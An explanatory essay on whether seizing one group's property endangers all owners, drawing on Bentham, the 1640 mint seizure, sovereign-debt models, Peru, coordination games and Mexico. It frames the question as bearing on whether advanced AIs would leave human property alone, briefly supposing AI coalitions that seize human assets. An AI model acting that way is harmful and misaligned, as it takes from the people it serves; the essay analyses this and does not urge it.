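# Does seizing one group's property put every owner at risk? The precedent argument, and whether it would hold among advanced AIs

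## What it means to say that one seizure endangers every owner

The precedent argument holds that when a state, or a coalition strong enough to act like one, seizes one group's assets, everyone else's property becomes less safe, so even the strong have a selfish reason not to take from the weak. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the classic statement. Economists have since built related ideas into models of government debt. The argument also features in a recent dispute over whether advanced AIs would leave human property alone. Advanced AIs here are AI systems that can do nearly all economic work better than humans and that act on lasting goals. Critics reply that whoever seizes the property can confine the damage to the victims.

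An English case from 1640 has most of the features that the precedent argument describes. In July of that year Charles I was fighting a rebellion in Scotland and had almost no money left, so he decided to take a third of the silver that merchants had brought to the royal mint, in the Tower of London, to be made into coin. He offered the owners 8 per cent a year, security on the customs revenue and a promise to repay them within six months. The Venetian ambassador Giovanni Giustinian reported in a dispatch of 27 July that this promise "is not believed" (British History Online, *Venice*, 1924). The economic historians North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, put the sum at £130,000 and mention numerous bankruptcies among the merchants.

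The silver belonged to Genoese merchants in Madrid, but the dispatch also describes the alarm of people who had lost nothing. Charles had not touched the Spanish Crown's money. However, Spain was sending coin through London to meet its needs in Flanders, and its ambassadors feared that Charles would take that too once he was under more pressure, as Queen Elizabeth had done before him. They rushed a courier to Madrid. The merchants warned the king in writing that Spain would stop shipping silver as soon as the news arrived.

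Expropriation is taking property from its owner by force or by law, without full compensation. The seizure of 1640 is a borderline case because the merchants eventually got their money back, at least according to *Charles I's Gold Confiscation Shortly before the English Civil War* (2018), a blog post on the origins of English banking that dates the seizure two years too early. The owners could not know in July that they would be repaid, so their property security, which is an owner's expectation of keeping an asset and its income, still fell. That expectation depends on the hazard of seizure, h, which is the chance per year that an owner loses an asset to expropriation. The precedent effect is the rise in other owners' hazard caused by the seizure of one group's property. It excludes the bankruptcies of 1640, because a ruined merchant's unpaid creditors lost money through the seizure that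 had already happened, not through a higher risk of another.

Owners' expectation of seizure can differ from their actual risk of it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham called the first "alarm" and the second "danger", and pointed out that either may exist without the other. Alarm alone is enough to make owners turn a silver fleet around, even if the king never meant to seize it.

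### How the damage could travel

Owners doubt a ruler's promise not to take their property because they can see that the ruler will later gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, and North and Weingast explain it with a loan. Once a king has the money, his wish to borrow again gives him some reason to repay, they argue, but that wish counts for least in a war that threatens his throne. The Stuart kings had a poor record of keeping promises. The forced loan of 1604–5 was nominally for one year, but the Crown still owed more than £20,000 of it at the end of 1609, and the loan of 1617 took eleven years to repay. James I also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 with a promise to limit the number, then sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. So people already knew before the events at the mint that the king's word on a loan was unreliable. Yet merchants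 had gone on leaving silver in the Tower, which suggests that they thought a deposit was a different matter. After July 1640 they could no longer think so. A seizure damages a ruler's credibility to the extent that it breaks a promise people still believed.

Owners also infer what kind of actor they are dealing with. Cole and Kehoe (1997) model this inference in *Models of Sovereign Debt*. Lenders in their model face a government that is either "normal", and honours a contract only when doing so is in its interest, or "honest", and suffers so much from breaking its word that it never does. The lenders cannot see which type it is, so they start with a probability p that it is honest and revise p after everything the government does. If a normal government would keep a given promise with probability σ, then after a kept promise the new probability is p / (p + (1 − p)σ). With p at 10% and σ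 at one half, one kept promise raises the probability to about 18%. One broken promise reduces it to zero, since an honest government would never break a promise, and later good behaviour cannot raise it again. The types of government people believe are possible determine whether the loss of trust spreads to all the government's relationships (a general reputation) or stays in the relationship or group where the breach happened (a partial one).

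Cole and Kehoe's real-world example is Peru. President Alan García came to power in 1985, capped foreign debt payments at 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of the foreign oil companies, one of which he eventually nationalised. Capital flight accelerated during the same period, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe interpret the flight as a judgement on García's respect for property in general. The timing fits, but investors had other reasons to leave a country with Peru's debts, and the paper contains no test to distinguish between these explanations.

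Credibility and character are close relatives, and one practical difference between them is what happens when the ruler changes. A new ruler may have a better character but inherits the old temptations. The Spanish ambassadors judged Charles by what Elizabeth had done, and she had been dead for 37 years. They were apparently thinking about what English monarchs do when they run short, more than about this one. (Spain had also gone on sending silver through London in spite of the memory, so the stain was not so deep as to stop the trade.)

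A seizure can also create danger from people other than the original taker, by weakening the shared rule against taking. Bentham argued that one robbery can help produce another in two ways, even though it adds nothing to what the next robber will carry off. It suggests the idea to people exposed to the temptation, perhaps along with a belief that robbery is easy. It also weakens what restrains them, because each unpunished offence makes punishment look less certain, and each person who joins in is visibly one fewer to be indignant about it. In later terms, the rule is partly a focal point, an outcome people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to settle on it. An unpunished seizure gives people reason to expect that others may not follow the rule.

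Jeremy Bentham's *Principles of the Civil Code* applies the same argument to governments. Bentham considers a legislator who takes a fifth of moneylenders' income by forcing down the rate of interest. He asks why the legislator would not take a second fifth, and argues that any reason for stopping there should have prevented the first step. He concludes that shaking one class's security shakes everyone's, and that small attacks on property prepare the way for larger ones. His evidence is Rome, where he says a habit of handing out conquered land led to endless demands for new divisions and helped bring on the general confiscations under the Triumvirs. One republic that ended in civil war is limited evidence, and his account of how robberies multiply is more persuasive than the history.

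Finally, investors demand a risk premium, which is extra return for bearing the risk of seizure. Bentham saw one in Rome too, where the Senate cancelled debts because interest was oppressive and interest promptly rose, since a high rate was "only the price paid for the risks". This premium is largely the price investors put on the broken promise, the bad character and the weaker rule, so adding it to those channels as a separate danger would be double counting. But it also has effects of its own, because a project worth starting at a required return of 4% may not be worth starting at 5%. North and Weingast base their history of England on this link. They argue that the more likely the sovereign is to alter property rights for private benefit, the lower the expected return on investment and the weaker the incentive to invest. Lenders do not always take their premium as interest. Bentham says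 that under the French monarchy, the king's lenders for a long time collected the taxes themselves and paid themselves out of the proceeds, which did great harm to the people and to the king's standing with them.

### What an untouched owner loses

The most obvious loss to other owners is the fear that they may be next. They can also lose indirectly, even if nobody ever robs them. If other people stop working and investing because they no longer trust that they will keep the results, there is less to buy, and even a secure fortune buys less. Bentham included both losses among the four evils of an attack on property. The other two, going without the thing and the pain of losing it, stay with the victim, while the fear of loss and the destruction of industry spread through society. The blogger guive draws the same distinction in *The case for AI property rights* when arguing that AIs would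 have reason to leave human owners alone.

Fear of seizure and lost production can harm owners separately. An owner with perfect protection has no direct fear but still suffers if the surrounding farms and workshops go idle. Conversely, a seizure might badly frighten people who hold idle gold but barely affect output. Bentham also thought that production falls gradually. The first act of violence discourages a few timid people, a second soon after leads the most prudent to cut back their enterprises, and people leave for good only when oppression becomes a habit. He wrote that industry recovers even from destructive wars, and that only a permanent cause, such as a tyrannical government, will freeze it. If that is right, a single seizure does other owners little harm through lost production unless they expect more to follow.

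The direct fear is easier to put into numbers. Take an asset that pays D a year for ever, and an owner who discounts future income at a rate r. A payment due in t years would be worth D·e^(−rt) today if it were certain. The owner will still hold the asset by then with probability e^(−ht), so the payment is worth D·e^(−(r+h)t). Adding up all the payments, treated as a continuous flow, gives

value = D / (r + h)

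A yearly hazard of seizure, h, lowers an asset's value just as an equal rise in the interest rate would. Suppose an asset pays D = 1 a year and the interest rate is r = 4%. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the asset is worth 1/0.041, or 24.4. If the hazard rises to 1%, the asset is worth 1/0.05, or 20, a fall of about 18% even though nothing has been taken from the owner. The risk premium equals h, so the return a buyer requires rises from 4.1% to 5%. The chance of losing the asset within thirty years rises from about 3% to about 26%.

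Patient owners lose the most. The same rise in the hazard reduces the property's value by 45% for an owner with a discount rate of 1%, but by only 8% for an owner with a rate of 10%.

The formula also gives a rough idea of when restraint would leave a coalition richer. Suppose the coalition seizes everything the victims own, and the hazard then rises from 0.1% to 1% for every owner, including the takers. The takers now hold all the wealth, but it is worth only 82% of its former value. They are poorer than before if the victims had owned less than 18% of the total, and richer if the victims had owned more, leaving aside any fall in production. The selfish reason for restraint is therefore stronger when the victims own little, because the gain depends on the victims' wealth and the loss on the takers' own.

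These figures rest on simplifying assumptions, most of which fit the events of 1640 poorly. The formula uses a constant hazard, but real alarm may fade if nothing more happens, or climb steeply after a second seizure. It treats the loss as total, but Charles took a third of the silver and offered interest. An owner who expects to lose only half of the asset, and to keep the rest safely afterwards, has correspondingly less to fear. The owner is also assumed to be risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome. Most people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin, so for them an 18% fall is probably too small. Finally, the formula holds D fixed, so it leaves out the indirect loss.

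The largest assumption is the jump in h from 0.1% to 1%, especially whether it applies to every owner or only to those who resemble the victims. In Bentham's example of a highway robbery, the news spreads across the whole country but especially alarms people who may have to travel the same road. The Spanish ambassadors plainly faced the same risk as the Genoese merchants. Depositors in England seem to have thought that they did too, since a chronology from the University of Exeter records that people made more use of goldsmiths' safes after the seizure. A landowner in Devon with no silver in London had less cause to worry. Owners judge whether a seizure concerns them by looking for a group line, a visible distinction such as nationality, religion or being an AI, and the positions in this debate differ on how much comfort such a line can give.

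## The case that seizing from one group damages trust everywhere

The case for a general precedent effect starts with what the taker is able to do next. Confining a seizure to one group shows owners who lost property this time, but it doesn't restrict that ability. North and Weingast, writing with Stephen Haber for the Hoover Institution, describe the dilemma. A market needs an enforcer strong enough to make people respect contracts and property rights, but any government that strong can also override those rights for its own benefit, by taking property outright or taxing away everything it earns. It usually has reasons to do so, since it needs revenue to survive and its most important supporters want favours at other people's expense. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets therefore need political institutions that limit the state's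 ability to confiscate wealth, as well as a well-designed economic system.

A government that can seize one group's property can also seize the property of owners it favours, so they are safe only while the favour lasts. North and Weingast describe how the Crown in Stuart England sold monopolies over existing trades, and looked for profitable trades whose members were not among the king's supporters. But the Crown also tried to take back much of what it had given its own supporters, which made supporting the king less valuable. James II later did something similar with political rights. He used new borough charters to shut the Whig opposition out of Parliament, then between 1686 and 1688 turned on his own supporters, who joined the Whigs in removing him.

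A ruler can try to make a promise believable by building a record of responsible behaviour, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break it. North and Weingast say that they have very seldom seen a good record suffice, because financial strain eventually drives rulers to break their agreements. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, England relied on rules. Parliament, which represented wealth holders, could veto changes to the terms of loans, and it earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

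Private borrowers benefited too. Interest rates on private credit roughly followed the government's, and trade in short-dated securities grew from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. North and Weingast take this as a sign that the promise to the government's lenders was part of a larger commitment to private rights, though they say the data are too sparse for a major test. Cox (2012) describes a continuing dispute in which other scholars find no sharp change at the Revolution in many of the things they measure. Even if North and Weingast are right, the episode is better evidence that limits on a ruler's power reassure owners everywhere than that a single seizure alarms them. Lending to the Crown continued after the seizure at the mint in 1640, and in 1672 the Crown suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

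### Why a good name among lenders may be worth nothing

Loss of trust deters a government only if it harms the government. Bulow and Rogoff (1988) proved in *Sovereign Debt*, a working paper published the following year, that under fairly general conditions the fear that default will make it hard to borrow again does not explain why countries repay foreign loans that nobody can force them to repay. Many economists in the 1980s had explained repayment this way.

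Their argument concerns a small country that deals with many competing foreign investors. The investors cannot seize the country's assets or obstruct its trade, so the worst they can do after a default is refuse to lend to it again. Foreign banks will still accept its deposits, and insurers will still sell it cover against a bad harvest if it pays in advance, because they don't need to trust a customer who pays first. The country can therefore wait until its debt is largest, stop paying, and put the money it would have sent to its creditors into deposits and insurance. This protects it against bad years at least as well as the loans did, and costs less.

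Cole and Kehoe give a simple version of the proof in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*. Suppose that every second year a government can start a project that costs 1 and pays 1.5 a year later, and that the interest rate is 10%. If it borrows 1 each time, it repays 1.1 and keeps 0.4. If it instead refuses to repay just once, it has the whole 1.5. It can spend 0.59 and deposit 0.91 abroad with bankers who accept anyone's deposits, whom Cole and Kehoe call "Swiss bankers". The deposit will have grown to 1 by the time the next project is due to start, so the government never needs another loan, and it has 0.59 to spend every second year instead of 0.4. Lenders can foresee this, so they do not lend in the first place.

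Bulow and Rogoff's result is only that a reputation for repaying loans does not help a small country borrow. They also show that creditors who can impose direct penalties can safely lend up to the value of those penalties. They considered the possibility that default also damages a country's "general image", perhaps by setting off a trade war, and accepted that this could support some lending, up to the amount the country would lose in the trade war.

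North and Weingast report that medieval states mostly honoured their debts, but that a series of major repudiations came when a second and usually more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. This is a problem for the precedent argument because a seizure is itself a source of funds, and a coalition that takes enough may have little further need for the trust of the people it took from.

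### How one breach exposes a government everywhere

Cole and Kehoe accept that governments can save abroad after a default and that a partial reputation cannot support debt. But they argue that governments need trust in many relationships at once, and that a government people consider "sleazy or untrustworthy" in one will lose trust in the others. They add a second group who must trust the government, whom they call workers, though they say the same equations fit a foreign company that drills an oil well or a Mexican who sets up a tortilla shop. Each puts in effort or money first and relies on the government not to tax away the return.

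The honest type of government now keeps its contracts with both investors and bankers. So a shopkeeper who hears that the government has cheated a foreign bank learns that it is not the honest type, even if the shopkeeper has never lent anyone money.

The effect on the shopkeeper is larger than it may seem. Suppose each shop produces 1.5 a year and its owner could earn 1 elsewhere. The owners think there is a 20% chance that the government is honest, and that a normal government would keep a given promise 75% of the time, so they put the chance that a promise will be kept at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. They will open their shops if the government promises to leave them at least 1.25, since 80% of 1.25 is 1. The extra 0.25 is a risk premium. If the government honours its debt to the foreign bank, the chance that it is honest rises from 20% to 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If it defaults, the chance falls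 to zero.

In the model, the owners close their shops at that point. They don't ask for 1.33, although 75% of 1.33 is 1, because the 75% held only while the government had a reputation to protect. The relationship lasts for a fixed number of years. In the final year, a government that everyone knows to be normal has no reason to keep its word, so nobody will invest. That leaves it with no future business to protect in the year before, so it would cheat then too, and nobody will invest that year either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

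The arrangement can last even if owners have very little belief in the government's honesty. With the figures above, and leaving the bank aside, Cole and Kehoe's formula implies that a one-in-a-thousand chance of honesty is enough to make a normal government keep its promises for the first 83 years of a century-long relationship and start to cheat only in the last 17 or so. A normal government gains so much from the owners' small doubt about its motives that it imitates an honest one for as long as it can. Cole and Kehoe do not claim that saintly governments exist, only that the people who deal with a government cannot be completely sure it has no hidden reason to behave well.

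This hidden doubt also makes the loss of trust general. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article, Cole and Kehoe examine a simpler version with no honest type and no final year. If everybody follows the rule "never deal with a government that has cheated anyone", the rule sustains itself, and debt is possible. But the rule "never deal with a government that has cheated people like me" also sustains itself, and under that rule the investors carry on as before after a default. The simpler version gives no reason to expect one rule over the other. Cole and Kehoe add the small chance of honesty to resolve this, because everyone can then learn from a default about whether the government is honest.

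Since cheating either group loses a normal government its reputation with both, a government willing to cheat one group might as well cheat the other. A normal government will therefore honour both contracts or break both. Yet real governments often seize property from one group alone, either because they misjudge the consequences or because they expect other owners to go on trusting them.

### Why the other relationship has to last

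Cole and Kehoe are best known for showing that a general reputation can support debt, but they also show that the spread of distrust is not enough by itself. The second result matters at least as much for the precedent argument. Suppose that the government's other relationship is a second loan, identical to the one above, from bankers in another country, and that distrust spreads perfectly, so a default on either loan ends both relationships. A government that gained by defaulting on one loan and saving the money would gain twice as much by defaulting on both, but it would also lose twice as much. Its decision therefore does not change, and no bank will lend.

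The government needs a relationship whose benefits are large and never run out. Cole and Kehoe give building a single space station as an example of one whose benefits do run out. The partners have a reason to behave well while the work is unfinished, but the value of their good relationship falls to zero within a limited time. A joint oil field may have the same problem, depending on the technology.

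The annual business with shopkeepers does not have this problem. Let R be the repayment due on the loan, N the number of shops, A what each shop produces in a year, w the return promised to each owner, and r the interest rate. If the government cheats everybody today, it keeps R + wN. From next year onwards it loses its share of the shops' output, (A − w)N a year for ever, which is worth (A − w)N/r today. It therefore keeps its word if

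R + wN ≤ (A − w)N / r

With R = 1.1, A = 1.5, w = 1 and r = 10%, a government with one shop gains 2.1 by cheating and loses 5, so it repays. If it has only a fifth of a shop, it gains 1.3 and loses 1, so it defaults. The shops must be a little over a quarter the size of the debt project to protect the loan.

A coalition considering whether to seize a group's property faces a similar calculation. Other owners may be horrified, but that deters the coalition only if it will still need their investment and cares enough about later years. A king fighting for his throne often cares too little about the future. At a discount rate of 50%, the lasting benefit from each shop in the example is worth 1, which is no more than the government could take at once by keeping the owner's return, so it will cheat however many shops there are.

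### Peru from 1985 to 1987

Cole and Kehoe offer Peru as an example of a general reputation at work. Capital flight accelerated after President García capped debt payments, even though the cap reduced the revenue his government would need and should have reassured owners who worried only about its finances. That is what one would expect if investors had changed their minds about García himself, and it makes Cole and Kehoe's interpretation more persuasive than the timing alone would.

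García had given domestic owners reason to feel safe. According to Country Studies' *The Garcia Government, 1985-90*, his campaign attacked foreign capital and the International Monetary Fund but carefully avoided attacking domestic capital, and the private sector regarded him as a lesser evil than the Marxist left. This common distinction between foreign and domestic owners lasted about two years, until he announced the plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies.

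*The Peruvian debacle* (1989), an article from the Universidad del Pacífico, blames that plan for the loss of trust. It argues that García's economic policy had worked at first and that the situation could still have been saved in mid-1987, but that expropriating the private banks broke the country's basic social contract. On this account, domestic owners lost faith when García moved to take their property, not when he broke his contracts with foreigners.

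Multinational Monitor's *Peru's Predicament* (1988) reported that capital flight had taken $560 million out of the country and that reserves had fallen by almost $1 billion in a year, to between $450 million and $500 million. These figures don't separate the effect of the breach with foreign creditors from that of the attack on the banks, because owners had seen both by then. Peru had also suffered years of capital flight and financial instability before García took office, so some of the money would probably have left anyway. Economists' tests on investors deserve more weight because they compare many seizures.

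Whichever account is right, Peru's bankers were unwise if they counted on being treated differently from foreign investors. In Bentham's terms, they may have been in danger before they felt much alarm. It is less clear whether the treatment of foreigners caused that danger. Breaking contracts in 1985 may have made it easier for García to consider the bank plan, which would be a precedent effect, or he might have gone after the banks anyway.

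### Honest towards whom?

The general reputation in Cole and Kehoe's model depends on assuming that an honest government hates to break any contract, whoever the partner is. This is a demanding kind of honesty, since plenty of people keep every promise to their own community but feel no discomfort about cheating a stranger, and a government could be the same. If owners think such a government is possible, what they can infer from a seizure changes considerably.

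Suppose that insiders think there is a 30% chance that a government is honest towards them, and it then seizes property from outsiders. A normal government would break its promise to outsiders half the time. The table shows what the insiders should believe after the seizure, depending on which kinds of honesty they had thought possible.

| What insiders believed beforehand | Chance that the government is honest towards insiders, before the seizure | After it |
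|---|---|---|
| 30% honest towards everyone, 70% normal | 30% | 0% |
| 10% honest towards everyone, 20% honest only towards insiders, 70% normal; a government honest only towards insiders also cheats outsiders half the time | 30% | 22% |
| The same percentages, but a government honest only towards insiders always cheats outsiders | 30% | 36% |

In the top row, which is Cole and Kehoe's case, the seizure proves that the government is normal. In the middle row, it rules out only a government that is honest towards everyone. That leaves honesty towards insiders, with a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and a normal government, with a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the chance of honesty towards insiders is 0.10/0.45, or 22%. In the bottom row, the weights are 0.20 and 0.35, so the chance is 0.20/0.55, or 36%. Insiders then trust the government more after the seizure than before, because they expect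 a government devoted to its own group to rob outsiders.

Even the fall to 22% may do the government very little harm. The small doubt that Cole and Kehoe's argument relies on also weakens the precedent effect. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of honesty can keep a century-long relationship going for 83 years, a government that has robbed outsiders can keep the insiders' business for almost as long as before, provided the insiders still see some small chance that it is honest with them.

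Cole and Kehoe concede that distrust would not spread under some kinds of uncertainty about the government. They call it obvious, without proving it, that lending would still survive whatever other types of government are possible, as long as one possible type hates breaking both contracts. This can be true if insiders treat any breach as the act of a normal government, because they will then withdraw, and the government will be afraid to default. But if no government is expected to default, Bayes' rule does not determine what insiders should think when one does. They may equally well conclude that this government is honest only towards people like them, and keep investing.

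So how much a seizure damages other owners' trust depends partly on what the government had promised the victims. If it had guaranteed everyone's property in the same words, the other owners have just seen it break the same guarantee they rely on. They have more reason to think their own guarantee still holds if the victims had been promised less. They would be safer still if they could act together against a government that robbed any of them, a problem Weingast later modelled as a coordination game.

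## The case that a seizure can be confined to one group

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled joint resistance as a game between a ruler and two groups. The ruler takes from both groups, one or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in. The ruler can also take from one group and share the proceeds with the other.

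In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) assigned payoffs to the game so that they could run it in a laboratory. The table shows what each side gains or loses in their version, compared with a round in which the ruler leaves everyone alone. A seizure destroys half of what the victim loses.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
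| The ruler takes from both, and neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| The ruler takes from A and pays B a share, and neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| The same, but A resists alone | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| The same, but both resist | The attempt fails | −1 | −1 |

If the players meet only once, B will not help A, because B gains 1 by standing aside and loses 1 by joining in. A can see this and submits too. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice, and leaving both groups alone is not an equilibrium of the single round.

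Repetition makes joint resistance possible. Suppose that each group resists any taking, from either of them, for as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever stands aside, both give up resisting and the ruler takes from both in every later round. When the ruler robs A and offers B a share, B can now gain 1 at once and lose 6 in every round after that, or it can lose 1 at once and nothing later. If δ is the value today of 1 in the next round, B will resist when

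6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2

This holds whenever δ is at least 1/4, so B does not have to be very patient. The ruler foresees the resistance and takes from nobody.

This is a simple case of the precedent argument, since B defends A out of fear for its own property. But that fear depends entirely on what everyone expects to happen after B stands aside. Cason and Mui point out that a different set of expectations is also self-sustaining. The ruler robs A in every round, whatever has happened before, and the two groups submit to this but would resist together if he ever took from both. B has no reason to help A, because helping would not change what the ruler does next. B collects 1 in every round and faces no risk of seizure, even though it sees the ruler rob A each time.

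The payoffs and the players' patience can be identical in the two cases, so the game alone does not determine whether A and B resist together. de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, reached a similar result for federations, where any division of the gains between the centre and the states can last if the game is repeated. They suggested that a constitution helps the states settle on one division by serving as a focal point. But A and B prefer different outcomes, because B is better off when the ruler robs A than when he robs nobody, even though the three of them together lose 3 a round. A could offer B more than the ruler does for B's help, but B would have to trust A to keep paying after the danger had passed.

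### What people do when they play the game

Cason and Mui had 378 students play repeated versions of the game, with the choices described in neutral terms. Repetition made rulers less likely to rob one group and pay the other, which Cason and Mui call divide-and-conquer, but rulers still did this at least half the time. When rulers tried to take from both groups in the first ten rounds, the groups resisted together and stopped them in 69% of cases. Rulers learned from this, and after those rounds 95.5% of their takings were from only one group.

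Rulers also punished beneficiaries who sided with the victim. In 22 of the eight-round games where the ruler kept taking in at least six rounds, the beneficiary resisted a divide-and-conquer attempt in the first round. The ruler then targeted that beneficiary in 18 of those 22 games. These players put themselves at risk by defending the victim, which is the reverse of the danger in the precedent argument. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the experimenters shuffled the labels so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted.

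Resistance could still work. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler ended by leaving both sides alone after at least one earlier attempt, and the beneficiary had resisted in 26 of them. Divide-and-conquer was substantially less common when the two sides could exchange private messages, and the most important factor was whether the beneficiary announced that it would resist. Cason and Mui later ran an experiment with a group in place of each individual and found the same rates of taking and resistance.

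Students playing for a few dozen dollars are a weak guide to what landowners or bankers would do. The game also leaves out investment, so the rulers could not discourage future production. But the players had repeated dealings and a shared enemy, and often still did not protect each other.

### Why an owner would punish a wrong done to a stranger

Joint resistance also requires owners to agree on what counts as a violation. The people who pay a tax may see it as robbery while everyone else sees it as ordinary government. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticise social scientists who equate law with a stable government that can enforce its own rules. In an earlier model, they left out the enforcing state to see whether people could uphold a legal order by themselves.

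A seller in that model deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance and do not care about each other. The seller can sometimes save money by cheating one of them. It can survive a boycott by one buyer but not by both. Neither buyer can observe what the other counts as cheating, so they need a public standard. A court, a guild or the village elders can supply one by declaring which acts are wrongful, even without any power to punish them.

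It is less obvious why a buyer would give up a profitable deal because the seller cheated somebody else. Hadfield and Weingast argue that she does it to protect herself. The other players are watching for signs that she still finds the standard worth defending. If she skips one boycott, they conclude that she will skip the next one too, which leaves the seller free to cheat both buyers.

A boycott can be worth joining even if the standard suits the buyer badly. Suppose each deal is worth 10 to her and costs 6, and an undeterred seller would make one deal in ten worthless. Her average profit would be 3, so a one-round boycott costs her 3. Complete protection would save her 1 a round, and at a discount factor of 0.9 those savings are worth 9 today. She will therefore join if the standard condemns at least a third of the acts she considers cheating, provided she is confident that the other buyer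 will join too.

If a ruler takes the seller's place, the model gives the legal-norm channel a basis in self-interest. Bentham thought each unpunished robbery weakens the restraint on the next, but in the model a single failure to punish destroys the restraint completely. Hadfield and Weingast suspect it would take several failures if people sometimes disagreed about what the standard required.

But the standard only has to protect the people whose help is needed to punish. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, a peasant, to two buyers from the elite. If the elite buyers can deter the seller alone, the model allows a standard that condemns only wrongs against the elite. The peasant gets protection if the boycott might fail without him. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* reports a similar condition in the literature on constitutions, where a self-enforcing constitution must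 advance the interests of the "politically important groups". Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy met this condition by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery.

This is a serious problem for the precedent argument, because the groups easiest for a coalition to rob are often those whose help nobody needs. Hadfield and Weingast give the victims some hope by conjecturing that a standard is more likely to become established if it refers to people in general and does not single anyone out. Owners must also be able to predict how the standard will apply, so one that covered a group last year and excludes it this year is less useful to everybody. But this doesn't help a group that the standard never covered, because robbing that group doesn't contradict what other owners predicted.

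### Security as a private good in Mexico

Economists often treat secure property as a public good, like street lighting, which a government cannot provide to one house without lighting the whole street. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer, 2003) argues that a government can instead enforce property rights only for chosen owners. Haber had also written, with North and Weingast, about the danger of a government strong enough to override the rights it protects. The book examines how such a government could make a believable promise to a few owners while promising the others nothing.

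The authors call their answer "vertical political integration". The favoured owners share their profits with a third party whose support the government needs. If the government robs the owners, the third party loses its share and has a reason to punish the government. The arrangement does not depend on the government's good character or general respect for property, and the government can take everything from an owner outside the arrangement without weakening the protection of those inside.

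Haber, Razo and Maurer use Mexico as their test case. The dictator Porfirio Díaz, who dominated the country from 1876 to 1911, enforced property rights selectively. Revolutions, civil wars, assassinations and coups followed until 1929. Haber, Razo and Maurer found that this turmoil had only a short-run effect on manufacturers' investment. The size, ownership and productivity growth of the sector changed little except between 1914 and 1917, and manufacturers later rebuilt their coalition with a different third party to enforce it. Mexican industry should have withered in those years if property were safe only under a stable government. Ponce Ugolini's (2006) review describes the book as a challenge to the classic view that respect for private property requires political stability.

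In Mexico, one group of owners did business through a long period when property rights in general were insecure, which makes confinement more plausible. But this evidence is indirect, because it comes from a study of the effects of political upheaval, not of how owners reacted when the government seized someone else's property. It also concerns manufacturers, who had a coalition to rebuild.

Even favoured owners depend on the coalition's survival. Suppose it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and an owner it protected then has a 40% chance of losing everything. His risk of seizure is 2% a year, even if the ruler never breaks a promise to him. At an interest rate of 4%, an asset that pays 1 a year is worth 1/0.06, or 16.7, to this owner, compared with 24.4 to someone whose risk is 0.1% a year. He might therefore prefer general protection to privileges that end when his patron loses power.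 But the Mexican manufacturers' recovery suggests that the chance of losing everything after a collapse can be fairly low for people the next government will also need.

### When a seizure reassures the ruler's supporters

The people around a ruler sometimes have more to fear if he leaves other people's property alone. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, studied how expropriation affects an autocrat's survival in office. Their appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, begins with a dictator and the organisation that put him in power, such as a group of officers. His backers worry that he will stop sharing with them and make a deal with the existing economic elite. He can promise to be loyal, but a disloyal dictator would make the same promise.

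Seizing the elite's property is more convincing proof of a dictator's loyalty to his backers because he loses a possible ally, and a disloyal dictator loses more because he wanted to keep that ally. In the model, the elite's wealth is 1, and a dictator who seizes it keeps a share r and leaves the rest to his backers. The backers can attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability p. Suppose they take a seizure as proof of loyalty and plan a coup against any dictator who spares the elite. A disloyal dictator could avoid the coup by seizing the property too, which would save him pr on average, so he will spare the elite if turning on them would lose him more than pr. A loyal dictator will seize the property if his own loss from turning on the elite is below r(1 + p)/2.

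With r at 0.4 and p at 50%, the two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.3. If a disloyal dictator would lose 0.25 by carrying out a seizure and a loyal one would lose 0.1, only the loyal one will do it. The seizure then shows his backers that he is loyal, while a dictator who respects the elite's property faces a coup. This reverses the precedent effect for the backers, because the seizure makes them feel safer. In an earlier example, insiders could trust a government more after it robbed outsiders if they believed it might be devoted to them alone, and Albertus and Menaldo give a reason for that belief.

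The signal works only within limits. If the coup's chance of success rises to 70%, imitating a loyal dictator is worth 0.28 to a disloyal one, which is more than he loses by doing it. He seizes the property too, and the backers learn nothing. The signal also disappears if a seizure is so damaging to the dictator that even loyal ones avoid it. More importantly for the precedent argument, the model contains no bystanders. It explains why the officers might feel safer, but a shopkeeper who belongs neither to the old elite nor to the dictator's circle could still conclude from the same seizure that he is less safe.

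Albertus, in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, analysed the roughly 15,000 land expropriations under Peru's military government between 1968 and 1980 and concluded that they make this account plausible. He also identified two other benefits to the regime: expropriation destroyed rivals who might have threatened it and provided resources to buy the support of groups that could otherwise have organised resistance. These benefits would make a seizure worthwhile even if nobody took it as a sign of loyalty, so the pattern of seizures alone is not strong evidence of reassurance.

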